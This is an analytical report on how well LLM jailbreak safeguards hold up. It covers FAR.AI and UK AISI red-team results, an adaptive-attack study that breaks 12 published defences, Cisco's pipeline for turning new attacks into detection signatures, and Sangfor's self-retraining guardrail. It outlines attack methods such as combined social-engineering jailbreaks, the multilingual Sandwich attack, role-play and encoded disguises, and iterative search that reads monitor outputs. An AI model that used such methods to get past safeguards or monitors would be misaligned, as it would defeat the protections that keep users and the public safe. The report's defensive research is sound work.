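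The red-teamer's advantage came from combining techniques well. Gleave says that almost none of them work alone, and that many of the best resemble social engineering, the tricks that con artists use on people. A developer who tests a defence against each technique separately could therefore miss most of their combined effect. But the red-teamer did not find new kinds of weakness. Across the ten pairs of model and domain for Grok and Gemini, expert-guided attacks tended to succeed more often where random attacks did, with a rank correlation of 0.93. Random search costs little and needs no expert, so a developer could use it to find which domains are weak, even though it finds few of the attacks that work there.

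### Why a known attack still works

Every weakness FAR.AI found belongs to a known class of attack that other developers already run defences against. For Grok and Gemini, the main delay in the exposure window therefore came after the attacks were public. The tests do not show how long that delay was, because they record whether a technique works, not when it first appeared.

Timm and colleagues attribute the strength of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to more than a year of work on layered safeguards. Anthropic added classifiers to a Claude model in May 2025, and OpenAI deployed several layers of defence with its ChatGPT Agent that July. Gemini and Grok resisted jailbreaks much better in biology than in most other domains, even if the judges' misses exaggerate the difference. Gleave thinks this shows that their developers know how to harden a model but had not yet done so in other domains.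 He adds that biology is easier to defend because the line between legitimate and dangerous questions is clearer than in chemistry or programming.

Newer models are not always better defended. In expert-guided attacks, none of the biological jailbreaks that worked on Grok 4.3 worked on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 had at least as many jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 in the other four domains. F5 Labs, the research arm of a security vendor, found a similar decline in its own tests. On its August 2026 security index, Grok 4.5 scored 45.20, compared with 70.28 for Grok 4.3 and 98.01 for Claude Fable 5.

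Anthropic's models have also regressed. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that the attack success rate fell from 5.76% on Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.72% on Fable 5, then rose to 8.19% at a point release, the kind of minor update that users barely notice. The success rate of single-message persuasion attacks rose from 0.42% to 7.63%. The July scores are therefore a poor guide to later versions of the same models.

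FAR.AI has turned its test into a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. It requires developers to deploy reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, so that no known or easily discovered version of these jailbreaks reliably gets usable help with weapons of mass casualty or cyberattacks. Failing is strong evidence of poor security, because other companies have already solved the problem. Passing is much weaker evidence of good security, because Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks.

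### What experts found when they could adapt

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, measures safeguards by how long its experts need to break them. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart between 2024 and 2025. An expert took 10 minutes to get past the first model's safeguards against biological misuse, using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the second model's safeguards took more than 7 hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, states that the institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested.

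Progress has been uneven. Some recent models still fell to basic public jailbreaks, and a model that was hard to break on biology could be easy to break on other subjects. AISI found almost no relation between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack, with ability explaining about 10% of the variation. The institute judges that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into them.

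GPT-5.6 was among the well-defended models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes several rounds of testing before the July launch, in which AISI reported jailbreaks and OpenAI worked on fixes. In every round AISI found universal jailbreaks in the cyber domain, often within hours. The card reports these results for the GPT-5.6 family as a whole, which includes the Sol model on which FAR.AI found none. Some of the jailbreaks let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding software flaws and developing exploits, with no apparent loss of skill. AISI expected further testing to turn up similar jailbreaks despite the fixes.

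The two results are compatible because the two tests gave attackers different information and freedom. FAR.AI's attacks were fixed in advance, so a refusal could not be used to improve the next attempt. AISI's experts could change an attack after each attempt. They could also read the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitor and the exact wording of its policy, and they saw in real time how the classifiers labelled each message. With that information, an attacker can tell which layer stopped an attack and work on that layer alone. AISI's experts could also invent unpublished techniques, while FAR.AI's search was limited to its 67 building blocks.

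The timing also matters, because FAR.AI ran its attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in the week of 13 July, after OpenAI had worked on AISI's findings. AISI also tends to use "universal jailbreak" in a more demanding sense. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work with developers, Davies describes it as a method that consistently yields harmful and accurate information over the many exchanges a serious project needs.

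Real attackers cannot observe the classifiers, so "within hours" overstates the danger from an ordinary user. Gleave estimates that a determined expert would need weeks to break OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. His estimate is for human attackers, but programs can also adapt their attacks. In February 2026 AISI published Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. FAR.AI excluded methods of this kind because searching against the live model for every attack and every request would have been too expensive.

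### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

The strongest evidence on how much adaptation matters comes from Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *The Attacker Moves Second* examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The researchers who built most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had usually tested them on fixed collections of old attacks or with general-purpose attack programs not adjusted to the defence.

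Nasr and colleagues attacked each defence in a loop:

1. Produce a batch of candidate prompts.
2. Try them on the defended model and score how close each one comes to succeeding.
3. Keep the most promising.
4. Use the scores to produce a better batch, and repeat.

They ran the loop in four forms. One used calculations on the model's internals, one trained a language model to write attacks and rewarded it for success, and one repeatedly altered the best prompts so far. The fourth relied on people, in an online competition with more than 500 participants.

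Attacks got past all 12 defences, with success rates above 90% against most of them. Two of the defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, are meant to stop prompt injection. Spotlighting marks the trusted text with special symbols, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. A standard set of fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1% against these two defences. The adaptive search had success rates above 95%, and people in the competition found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching.

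A third defence, RPO, comes closer to updating itself. It automatically searches for a protective instruction that stops a collection of earlier attacks. Nasr and colleagues broke it with a success rate of 98%. They found no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked on models with and without these prompt-based defences.

Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attacker a large computing budget to find out whether a defence could be broken, while FAR.AI and AISI ask how much money or time it takes. Developers need both answers. A defence that fails after a day of computing may still stop most casual misuse, but it offers little protection against a state or a well-funded gang. Nasr and colleagues also tested each defence by itself, whereas an attacker must get past several layers at once in a deployed model such as Claude Fable 5.

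Gleave puts a lot of weight on those layers. He mostly thought the problem was unsolvable for a decade, but now believes that defenders have the advantage in one important case, stopping a model from giving detailed help with a harmful project over a long conversation. An attacker only has to change an image classifier's output once to fool it, whereas a jailbroken model has to understand the harmful request and keep answering it for thousands of words without any monitor noticing. The AISI results partly support this. Layers have made attacks slower and more expensive, but the institute's experts still got through every time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly states that safeguards remain consistently breakable, but that developers have greatly raised the effort needed to break them.

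### Scoring a defence on past attacks

The easiest way to test a self-updating defence is on more attacks from the library it learned from. Its score will then tend to rise after each update, whether or not it has become better at stopping new attacks.

OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of computing to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, then tested the best one on a set of cybersecurity tasks. With the blocking safeguards off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, almost the same as the 83.6% it solved without a jailbreak. With the safeguards on, the attack at first succeeded on 10.0%. OpenAI then strengthened the safeguards, and the rate for that attack fell to zero. But AISI's testers, who were free to look for other attacks, found universal jailbreaks in every round.

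The same caution applies to rapid response, which Peng and colleagues tested only on attacks prepared in advance. A harder test would give an attacker access to the repaired guardrail and a stated budget, and measure how much of the budget the attacker needed to get past it. Developers would have to repeat the test after every important update, since a retrained classifier has different weak points. Skilled attackers are expensive, so it makes sense to run a fixed set of attacks first, as FAR.AI did, and save adaptive testing for defences that pass.

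A fixed set of techniques also becomes less useful as a test once developers know what is in it. Timm and colleagues suggest that developers could generate millions of combinations of the techniques and use them to build better safeguards. This would close gaps that attackers can exploit today, but it would also let a model pass Version 1.0 of the standard by learning to resist 67 techniques, without becoming much harder for an adaptive attacker to break. FAR.AI plans to revise the standard as attacks develop and to add adaptive methods in later versions.

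## Cisco's pipeline from new research to detection rules

FAR.AI found that publicly known techniques still worked on two leading models. Cisco, which makes network equipment and security software, has a system meant to keep defences current by turning newly published attacks into detection rules and training data. These go into the guardrails of AI Defense, which Cisco launched in January 2025 (Cisco, 2025). Most public information about the system comes from Swanda and colleagues, who all worked for Cisco.

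Cisco has published dates for its handling of only one attack. *Sandwich attack*, posted on 9 April 2024, introduced this jailbreak, which mixes several languages in one prompt. It places a harmful question among harmless ones and exploits models' weaker safety training in less common languages.

### From a new paper to the analyst's queue

Each night the software collects whatever its sources published in the previous 24 hours. The sources include security blogs, vulnerability databases, threat intelligence vendors and three subject categories of arXiv, a website where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review. Analysts can add sources by hand, and Cisco's own researchers contribute attacks they have found. The software drops duplicates, then extracts and summarises the text.

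The software then compares each item with a list of priorities that Cisco's staff maintain. The list includes models and applications that attackers are likely to target, as well as attack techniques. Leading models rank high because attackers gain more from breaking them. Prompt injection ranks high because attackers use it often and it can do a lot of damage. Staff can also add priorities that expire after 30, 60 or 90 days.

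The comparison produces a score:

P = (T + 0.5M + S + 0.5E) / 3

- T is the priority of the attack technique, averaged if there are several.
- M is the average priority of the affected models or applications.
- S is the credibility of the source.
- E is ease of implementation, which combines how easy and likely the attack is to be used, whether a signature could detect it, and whether example data or code is available.

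P runs from 0 to 5. Items above an undisclosed threshold go to an analyst, and the rest go into an archive. Swanda and colleagues also mention affected models in their definition of T, which would count models twice, but they treat T as techniques alone when they explain the weights.

The scores below are invented.

| Attack | T | M | S | E | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-priority technique, fairly credible source | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4.0 |
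| The same attack, source with low credibility | 5 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 3.33 |
| Low-priority technique, most credible source | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3.33 |
| Technique missing from the list, source with low credibility | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1.67 |

Swanda and colleagues call the technique the primary factor, but source credibility has the same weight. A top-priority technique from a doubtful source therefore gets the same score as a minor one from an excellent source. If the threshold were 3.5, an analyst would see the attack in the first row, but the same attack in the second row would go into the archive.

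### Why low credibility for arXiv papers matters

Swanda and colleagues give arXiv papers a lower credibility score because they aren't peer-reviewed and some are theoretical. This sensibly protects analysts' time, since many published attacks never appear in the wild, and makes it harder for someone to waste that time with a fake paper. But peer review usually takes months, so the rule lowers the priority of new research when early warning is most useful.

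The treatment of unfamiliar techniques makes this worse. If a technique is not on the priority list, T defaults to the lowest score, presumably 0 since the range is 0 to 5. With a credibility score of 1, such an attack cannot score above 2.0 even if M and E are both 5. A new variation on a listed technique would keep its priority, so the problem affects only new kinds of attack, which existing detectors are also most likely to miss.

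E has a similar side effect. It goes up when a signature could catch the attack, so it partly measures how easily defenders can write a rule for it. An attack that no text pattern can catch may rank lower, even though it needs the slower remedy and would benefit most from an early start.

Analysts can correct these scores, but they mostly look at what the software has flagged, so they can easily miss an attack that it archived by mistake. Running each published attack against a test model would help catch these mistakes, because an attack that works deserves attention regardless of who wrote the paper.

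Research with a low credibility score can still get a quick response. The Sandwich attack, for example, came from an arXiv paper, and the team had a defence against it in three days, though the team may not have been using this formula in 2024.

### What the analyst adds

The queue shows each item's date, title, affected models, techniques and reported attack success rate. When an analyst opens an item, a language model drafts a report from the source text. The draft explains how the attack works and what skills it needs, estimates the risk to deployed systems, and suggests ways to detect the attack, including whether a signature would be suitable. It may include step-by-step instructions for the attack. The system stores the reports in a searchable internal library called IntelHub, which would be valuable to an attacker if it leaked.

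The analyst checks the draft against the original source, looks for harmless requests that a new rule might block, and compares the attack with earlier ones to see whether existing rules already cover it. Swanda and colleagues do not list running the attack on a model among these checks, so an analyst can confirm that the draft matches the paper without finding out whether the paper's claims are correct.

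An item could easily wait in the queue longer than nightly collection and machine drafting take combined. Swanda and colleagues acknowledge that the work must grow without overwhelming the threat intelligence team.

### Why the signature comes first

For some attacks the analyst writes a signature in YARA, a tool that security teams developed to identify malicious software. A YARA rule lists patterns, such as phrases or character sequences, and states which combination counts as a match. For example, a rule might flag a prompt only if it contains two of three phrases and has a particular layout. Software looks for patterns that might suit a rule, but a person writes the rule. Swanda applied YARA to prompts in an earlier open-source tool, Vigil.

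The team can release a signature quickly because it changes the decision only on text that matches. They can search stored prompts to see every decision that would change. Retraining a classifier can shift its score on any prompt, including ones unrelated to the new attack, so it requires more training data, more testing and a slower release. The signature gives some protection in the meantime.

Signatures also help the team release new models. If testing shows that a retrained classifier keeps making the same mistake, the team can correct it with a signature instead of training the classifier again.

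### Which attacks a text pattern can catch

A pattern works best when attackers copy a prompt and change only the harmful request, as users of the JailbreakChat templates did. A rule that matches the fixed wording then catches every use of the template.

Matching fixed phrases fails when an attack's wording changes but its method stays the same. Persuasion has no fixed phrase to match, and neither does a conversation that moves towards a forbidden subject over many harmless-looking messages. Signatures had the same trouble with the unseen variants in Peng and colleagues' experiment.

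The Sandwich attack is somewhere in between. A rule could match the instructions in the published examples, but attackers can change the languages and surrounding questions, and a harmless request, such as a homework question, may also ask for several answers in different languages. Robust Intelligence's *AI Cyber Threat Intelligence Roundup* (2024) reports that attackers have to adjust the prompt by hand to make it work, so a rule based on the published wording would probably miss many successful versions.

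Attackers can also disguise text that a rule would otherwise match, for example with unusual characters or an encoding. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) describes a common remedy, in which software converts look-alike characters to a standard form, removes extra spaces and decodes common encodings before matching. This works against disguises that the developers anticipated, but not against paraphrases.

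Broad patterns cause the opposite problem, which is false alarms. *From Attack Simulation to SIEM Rule* (2026) gives a rule for spotting a well-known role-play jailbreak in an application's logs, with a keyword list that includes "jailbreak" and "grandmother". The rule lists researchers discussing jailbreaks as a likely source of false alarms, and a request for help with a grandmother's birthday card could also trigger it. False alarms are a nuisance when the rule only alerts an analyst, but if it blocked requests, it would turn customers away.

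*Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (Gakh and Bahsi, 2025) compares three open-source detectors, and its results suggest that Swanda's approach can keep false alarms low. Vigil, which uses YARA rules, was the best choice where a very low false positive rate mattered most, while Rebuff suited average needs better. Vigil also uses other checks, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the rules. One of those checks, which looks for a secret marker word to detect leaks of a system's hidden instructions, was ineffective.

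### Training data and labels

While the signature is in use, the team adds the new technique, which may span several messages, to the program that generates training attacks from a set of harmful requests. The program labels each example with its technique and type of harm, so the team can later check whether a classifier is weak on a particular technique or type of harm.

Cisco's *AI Defense Updates* describes a related product for testing customers' models. The product uses more than 50 techniques and more than 100 harmful requests. Combining every technique with every request would give at least 5,000 attacks, and one new technique would add at least 100. Cisco has not published equivalent figures for the guardrail's training data.

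The classifier also needs correctly labelled ordinary prompts. In the 2025 system, labels drew on several language models, human labellers, signature matches and the original sources. The human labellers concentrated on borderline cases and on prompts that the guardrail had flagged for customers, and their labels showed when the automatic ones were drifting.

Cisco has since begun to automate more of this work. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, replaced short definitions of each harm with documents of more than 300 lines, which a language model rereads for every conversation it labels. An expert decides what the category should mean and approves changes to the document, but no longer labels individual conversations. Two leading models disagreed on up to 66 conversations in 1,000 when using paragraph-length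 definitions, but on fewer than 3 when using the long documents.

That is a large gain in consistency, but two models can agree and both be wrong. The experiment covered harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime, so it is weak evidence about labelling new jailbreaks. If people stop labelling conversations, Cisco will need another way to notice mistakes that the models share.

### Releasing an update and taking it back

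The team releases each new version of a guardrail beside the old one, keeps both unchanged and gradually moves customers to the new one. If something goes wrong, it sends their traffic back to the old version without rebuilding anything.

A new signature goes through three stages:

1. The software runs it against every stored prompt and reports which decisions differ from those of the previous set of signatures.
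2. The full guardrail, including the new signature, processes a large collection of prompts in a test environment. The classifier has not changed, so the system reuses its saved scores, which makes this step quick and cheap.
3. Customers receive the signature gradually, after an optional period in shadow mode.

Stored traffic is a good but limited check on false alarms. If a new rule matches none of 1 million harmless stored prompts, its true false positive rate is probably below about 3 in a million. On a service with 5 million requests a day, that could still mean up to 15 false alarms daily, which is tolerable for one rule but not for hundreds. The estimate also assumes that the stored prompts resemble the customer's. Cisco can store customers' prompts only with their permission, so a customer who keeps its traffic private may get a less reliable test.

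A new classifier takes longer. The team compares it with the current version on selected prompts, and threat analysts and the model's developers review the differences. Once they have fixed the worst problems, they run the new classifier in shadow mode on live traffic. Before moving customers over, they check for changes in the false positive rate, the share of attacks caught and the total number of flags.

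Shadow mode shows whether the new version would block more requests than the old one. It is much less useful for testing whether the new version catches a new attack, because the traffic may not contain examples of that attack yet. That has to be tested with generated attacks, so the results are reliable only to the extent that those attacks resemble what attackers will do.

Gradual release also leaves the last customers to move exposed for longest, in exchange for a lower risk of disruption. Oracle gives its customers more say in this trade-off by letting them choose a guardrail version and stay on it (*Pin a Guardrails Version in OCI Generative AI*, 2026). This keeps the guardrail's behaviour stable, but customers who stay on an old version may miss protection that a newer one adds.

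### What Cisco has measured

Swanda and colleagues report no measured response time or detection rate. The only timings they give are that collection runs nightly and that a model release takes days or weeks. They state that use by business customers has validated the platform's effectiveness, but give no supporting figures. They also don't report how many attacks the system has processed or how many led to a signature. Chang (2026) described the same pipeline in a February conference presentation, *AI Security at Cisco and Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework*, also without performance figures.

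The only published response time is for the Sandwich attack. According to Cisco, the team had added examples of the attack to its testing product and added detection logic to its guardrail by 12 April, three days after the paper appeared. On 26 April the team used the attack while testing a customer's models. Three days is fast, but Cisco chose to publicise this one success and does not report how many Sandwich prompts the new logic caught. The team was then part of Robust Intelligence, a start-up that Cisco bought later that year, so the case is weak evidence of how quickly the system works now.

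In *Inside AI Guardrails*, Sendín (2026) tested several companies' guardrails on 80,000 Dutch prompts, and Cisco's AI Defense had the highest F1 score, 0.845. It caught about 84% of attacks, and about 15% of its flags were false alarms. Cisco calls the test independent, but Sendín works for ML6, which had announced two months earlier that it was joining Cisco's design partner programme for AI Defense (ML6, 2026). The test measured performance at one point in time, so it cannot show how quickly Cisco updates AI Defense to stop new attacks.

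Cisco reports false positive rates of 2.3% to 5.8% in its own test across nine languages. It says the rate would be much lower in real use, because attacks made up about 14% of the test and are rarer in ordinary traffic. But the false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that are wrongly flagged, so it does not depend on how common attacks are. It would fall only if customers' harmless requests were easier to judge than those in the test, or if customers set a higher threshold for flagging requests and accepted more missed attacks. At 2.3%, a service with 5 million harmless requests a day would wrongly flag about 115,000.

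## Sangfor's guardrail that retrains on the attacks it missed

Unlike Cisco, Sangfor Technologies, a security company in Shenzhen, has published how long each step of an update takes for SESG (Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails), the system that updates its commercial guardrail. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, by Sangfor staff and researchers from two Chinese universities, covers six SESG updates between April and June 2026. Each took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. Sangfor's blue team had needed 40 to 90 hours to do the same job by hand.

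The guardrail is a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, small enough to run beside a much larger one. It labels each conversation harmful or harmless and adds a broad category and a short reason. Sangfor trained the first version on about 200,000 records in Chinese and English and put it into service on 30 March 2026. Before SESG, the blue team found each new attack, analysts assessed it, annotators labelled examples and engineers retrained the guardrail. Together they could handle three or four new threats a month.

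### How SESG notices a gap

The guardrail can miss a familiar kind of harm when the request is rewritten in an unfamiliar form, such as classical Chinese. It can also miss an ordinary-looking request for a kind of harm absent from its training data, such as gambling tips.

Sangfor's blue team manually collects new jailbreak techniques from customer reports, its own red-team exercises, research papers and security forums, because it considers automatic detection of such varied attacks unreliable.

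New kinds of harmful content also reach the blue team through customers, and here SESG adds an automatic check for conversations unlike anything in the training data:

1. A language model converts each conversation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. The software finds the ten training examples closest in meaning and averages their distances from the conversation.
3. It keeps the conversation if the average is above a threshold.
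4. It groups similar conversations together and sends any group of 30 or more to the blue team.

The average distance is the novelty score:

novelty score = average of (1 − cosine similarity) over the ten nearest training examples

Cosine similarity is close to 1 for texts with nearly the same meaning and close to 0 for unrelated ones. A score of 0.05 would therefore mean that the training data contains texts very similar to the conversation, and a score of 0.6 that it contains none.

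The software sets the threshold by scoring every training example against the rest of the training data and taking the 99th percentile, the score that only 1% of examples exceed. It recalculates the threshold after each update, so a category no longer counts as new once the guardrail has learned it.

This threshold alone would give the blue team too many conversations to review, because about 1% would score above it even if traffic matched the training data exactly. Requiring a minimum group size removes isolated outliers. The blue team then decides whether each remaining group is a new harm, a harmless change in what customers ask about, or noise.

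The score measures how unusual a subject is, which is only loosely related to how harmful a request is. One of the six threats was confident but dangerous safety advice, for example about gas leaks. Such advice is close in meaning to correct advice, so its score could stay low if the training data already covered gas leaks.

The researchers do not report how many threats the novelty score found. They say such gaps come to light mainly through customers, such as a bank that notices gambling requests getting past the guardrail. The evidence for SESG therefore mostly concerns what happens after someone has noticed a threat.

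### Writing harmful and harmless examples in pairs

Once the blue team confirms a threat, it writes a brief that explains how the threat works, how it differs from harmless requests, and what counts as success for the attacker. For example, coaching someone to bet or cheat at gambling is harmful, but discussing regulation or discouraging gambling is not, even if the words are the same. The brief also includes at least 30 examples. Human confirmation also makes it harder for an attacker to poison the training data.

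Three language models then write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmful. SESG uses several models partly because a single model refuses too many of these writing tasks.

A model works out rewriting rules from examples of a new jailbreak technique and applies them to plain requests from a pool of more than 100,000 that people have already labelled harmful or harmless. Each request keeps its label after rewriting. The harmless rewrites teach the guardrail that classical Chinese, for example, is not dangerous in itself. Peng and colleagues also added harmless queries when they retrained a guardrail, but theirs were ordinary chatbot queries that did not imitate the attack.

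For a new kind of harm, all the harmless examples are on the same subject as the harmful ones. A request for betting strategy might be paired with a question about how banks detect illegal gambling money. If the harmless examples were about cooking and travel, the guardrail could score well by flagging every mention of gambling.

Another AI agent derives instructions from the brief and uses them to check each example's format and label. It also checks the batch as a whole. For a jailbreak technique, the harmful examples must cover all ten of Sangfor's harm categories, and 20–30% of the harmless ones must be written to be hard to tell from attacks. Batches that fail go back for repair. These checks would miss a mistake in the brief, because the agents that write the examples and the agent that checks them all rely on the brief.

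Sangfor's ten categories follow the law in the place where it deploys the guardrail. They include terrorism and cybercrime, but also denial of fundamental state institutions and disinformation that harms the country's reputation. One of the six threats was false claims about which country a territory belongs to. SESG enforces whatever boundary the blue team writes, so it could tighten political censorship as quickly as it blocks a new jailbreak.

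### Choosing the examples the guardrail gets wrong

SESG does not train on all 4,000 examples. The deployed guardrail first judges each one eight times. An example counts as hard if the guardrail gets it wrong even once, or if its average confidence is 0.8 or lower. The rest are easy. SESG keeps every hard example and adds some easy ones with the same label:

easy examples kept = rate × number of hard examples with that label

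The rate is 50% for the label the guardrail handles better and 25% for the other, up to the number of easy examples available. The rates differ because a guardrail tends to err in one direction on an unfamiliar threat. The first version of Sangfor's guardrail caught only 42.6% of the harmful gambling requests. On role-play it caught 97.4% of attacks but also blocked 66.9% of harmless requests, so that update mainly had to reduce false alarms.

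The published totals for role-play imply roughly this selection:

| Role-play examples | Harmless (often misjudged) | Harmful (usually caught) |
|---|---|---|
| Generated | about 2,000 | about 2,000 |
| Hard, all kept | 1,104 | 570 |
| Easy, kept | 276 | 285 |
| Total kept | 1,380 | 855 |

The hard examples alone are 66% harmless, and adding the easy ones lowers that to 62%, so the final set is only slightly more balanced.

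To test the method, the researchers compared it with three alternatives. Their F1 scores run from 0 to 100.

| Training examples | Gambling: number | Gambling: F1 | Role-play: number | Role-play: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4,000 | 97.3 | 4,000 | 98.5 |
| Hard only | 2,080 | 90.1 | 1,674 | 89.4 |
| Rates reversed | 2,980 | 94.0 | 2,368 | 97.3 |
| SESG's rates | 2,740 | 98.6 | 2,235 | 98.4 |

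Dropping the easy examples clearly hurts performance, much as Piet and colleagues found when they retrained only on the prompts their detector was least sure about. The drop on role-play is probably smaller than the table suggests, though. The reported F1 score of 89.4 looks like a copying error, because it is identical to the catch rate for the same test, and the F1 score calculated from that catch rate and the false positive rate is about 93.6.

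Reversing the rates raised the false positive rate on gambling from 1.5% to 8.0%, which supports correcting for the direction of the guardrail's mistakes. But using all 4,000 examples worked as well on role-play and made only about nine more mistakes in 756 cases on gambling. The main benefit of the selection is therefore a smaller training set. Even that reduction is small if each update also retrains on the original 200,000 records, because SESG left out fewer than 1,800 examples in either test.

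### Release, repair or start again

SESG trains a new model from the original base each time, using all the examples it has kept so far. If an update goes wrong, Sangfor can discard it without carrying its faults into the next one. A fixed rule then decides what to do with the new model:

| F1 on the new threat | Largest fall on any earlier threat | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Below 90 | Any | Generate new training data |
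| 95 or higher | 5 points or less | Release |
| Anything else | Anything else | Repair |

The repair stage uses reinforcement learning. The model answers each example eight times, and a program rewards correct labels and penalizes missed attacks more heavily than false alarms. If the model still falls short, it gets new data, and if that fails too, the blue team takes over.

Two of the six updates needed repair, which raised the score on classical Chinese from 92.7 to 96.7 and on role-play from 93.5 to 98.4. The role-play repair also improved the scores on all four earlier threats, but the score on mathematical disguises, which the guardrail had not yet learned, fell from 73.2 to 68.7. This is only one case, but it suggests that intensive training on known threats can weaken a guardrail against the next one.

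The rule compares each new model with the one just before it, so small losses could add up. A guardrail that lost four points on an old threat at each of five updates would pass every time and end up 20 points worse. This did not happen in Sangfor's six updates. Comparing each new model with the best earlier score would prevent this buildup.

The bar of 95 also allows a fair number of false alarms. The model trained with reversed rates scored 94.0 on gambling while wrongly flagging 8% of harmless requests, so a model that did only slightly better could be released. These harmless requests are harder to judge than ordinary traffic, but they come from customers with legitimate reasons to discuss gambling.

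### Where the 16 hours go

| Step | Hours |
|---|---|
| The blue team confirms the threat and writes the brief | 2 |
| Language models write the examples | 5 |
| The checking agent tests and selects them | 3 |
| SESG trains the guardrail on eight Nvidia H100 processors | 6 |
| **Total** | **16** |
| Repair, if needed | 8 |
| **Total with repair** | **24** |

The researchers say that SESG takes roughly a fifth of the time of the manual process, which was slow partly because people often had to label, train and inspect several times. But that holds only at the slow end of the manual process's range of 40 to 90 hours, since SESG's 16 hours is 18% of 90 but 40% of 40.

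These hours cover only part of the exposure window. They are counted from when the blue team begins to confirm a threat, so they exclude the time taken to notice it. They also exclude Sangfor's review before release. The researchers say the pace of updates now depends on that review and on how quickly new threats surface.

The minimum of 30 examples can delay the discovery of a new harm. Suppose the harm accounts for one request in a million on a service with 5 million requests a day. Even if the novelty score flagged every case, collecting 30 would take six days, and the 16 hours of work would be a tenth of the total delay. A harm that appears only 20 times might never reach the blue team this way, so attackers could avoid detection by using a new approach sparingly. The smallest of Sangfor's test sets, for dangerous safety advice, has only 128 harmful cases because the threat was rare in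 traffic, so a threat several times rarer could easily go unnoticed.

The delay should be shorter for a jailbreak technique published in a paper, because the blue team can take examples from the paper or write its own instead of waiting for them to appear in customers' traffic.

### Scores before and after

The table shows F1 scores on the six threats, in the order Sangfor added them. The last column gives the highest score among eight guardrails that their makers had not updated for these threats.

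| Threat | Just before its update | Just after | After all six updates | AdaptiveGuard | Best static guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 | 93.6 | 93.4 |
| False territorial claims | 24.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 | 18.8 | 27.1 |
| Dangerous safety advice | 70.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 70.1 | 88.8 |
| Help with gambling | 60.0 | 98.6 | 98.2 | 86.4 | 84.2 |
| Role-play | 87.3 | 98.4 | 97.9 | 94.5 | 86.6 |
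| Requests disguised as mathematics | 68.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 | 92.5 | 78.4 |

The guardrail kept what it learned, and its score on each earlier threat changed by less than a point between the update for that threat and the final one. But the early updates did little to prepare it for later threats. Its score on help with gambling rose only from 52.4 to 60.0 over the three updates before the gambling update, so it needed a separate update for nearly every new threat.

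Scores above 95 straight after an update are less impressive than they look, because Sangfor's rule is to release only models that score that high. Sangfor also built the tests largely from harmful requests the guardrail had missed and harmless ones it had wrongly flagged. These tests are good for checking whether an update fixed a problem, but they make the earlier version look worse than a random sample of similar requests would.

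Some of the tests are small. The score of 99.2 on dangerous safety advice corresponds to two mistakes in 184 cases. Only 56 of those cases are harmless, so the true false positive rate could be about 5% even if the guardrail flagged none of them.

The low scores for territorial claims are partly a matter of policy, since the makers of other guardrails may not have intended them to block false statements about which country a city belongs to. On the three jailbreak techniques, where the guardrails' aims are more alike, SESG beats the best static guardrail by between about 3 and nearly 19 points.

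The researchers also tested the guardrail on attacks that did not come from Sangfor's customers. They took or rebuilt three published jailbreak collections, one for each technique, and the final version's F1 scores were 94.0, 97.1 and 92.4. Those collections contain no harmless requests, so the scores are higher than the share of attacks caught, which works out at 89%, 94% and 86%. The final version missed 14% of the mathematical attacks, down from 44% for the first version, but its F1 score of 92.4 on them was below the 97.0 it reached on Sangfor's own traffic.

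The guardrail's scores on six general safety benchmarks stayed stable, changing by −0.2 to +3.0 points between the first version and the last, although one fell four points in a single update before recovering. When the researchers repeated the whole sequence with three other base models, of two to eight billion parameters, each finished with at least 95 on all six threats, which suggests the training method does not depend on one model. The repeat used the same confirmed threats, though, so it tested only how well SESG learns them.

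Sangfor sells the guardrail. Two of the eight researchers work for the company, and a third was an intern there during the research. Sangfor also supplied the traffic and the manual process used for comparison, and chose which six of the 15 threats to test. The team has released its test sets, so outsiders can check the scores on those six threats, but they can't check the reported hours or how the guardrail does on the other nine.

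### Why AdaptiveGuard's trigger stayed silent

*AdaptiveGuard*, the adaptive guardrail that needed a median of two updates to block each test attack, starts an update when a prompt looks unlike its training data. It measures how far the prompt's internal representation is from the average safe prompt and the average unsafe one:

d = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

Here f is the representation of the prompt being checked, μ is the average for one class, and Σ describes how much the training prompts vary. A prompt counts as new if the smaller of the two distances is above a threshold, which is again a 99th percentile.

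In its developers' tests, AdaptiveGuard's trigger caught 95.5% of 1,050 prompts from ten jailbreak methods. Many of those methods produce strange-looking text, such as encoded requests or long, elaborate templates. The ordinary prompts in the training data all had fewer than 100 characters, so the trigger may have been responding partly to length. The developers measured adaptation only on prompts the trigger had caught, so the two-update figure doesn't measure adaptation to attacks it missed.

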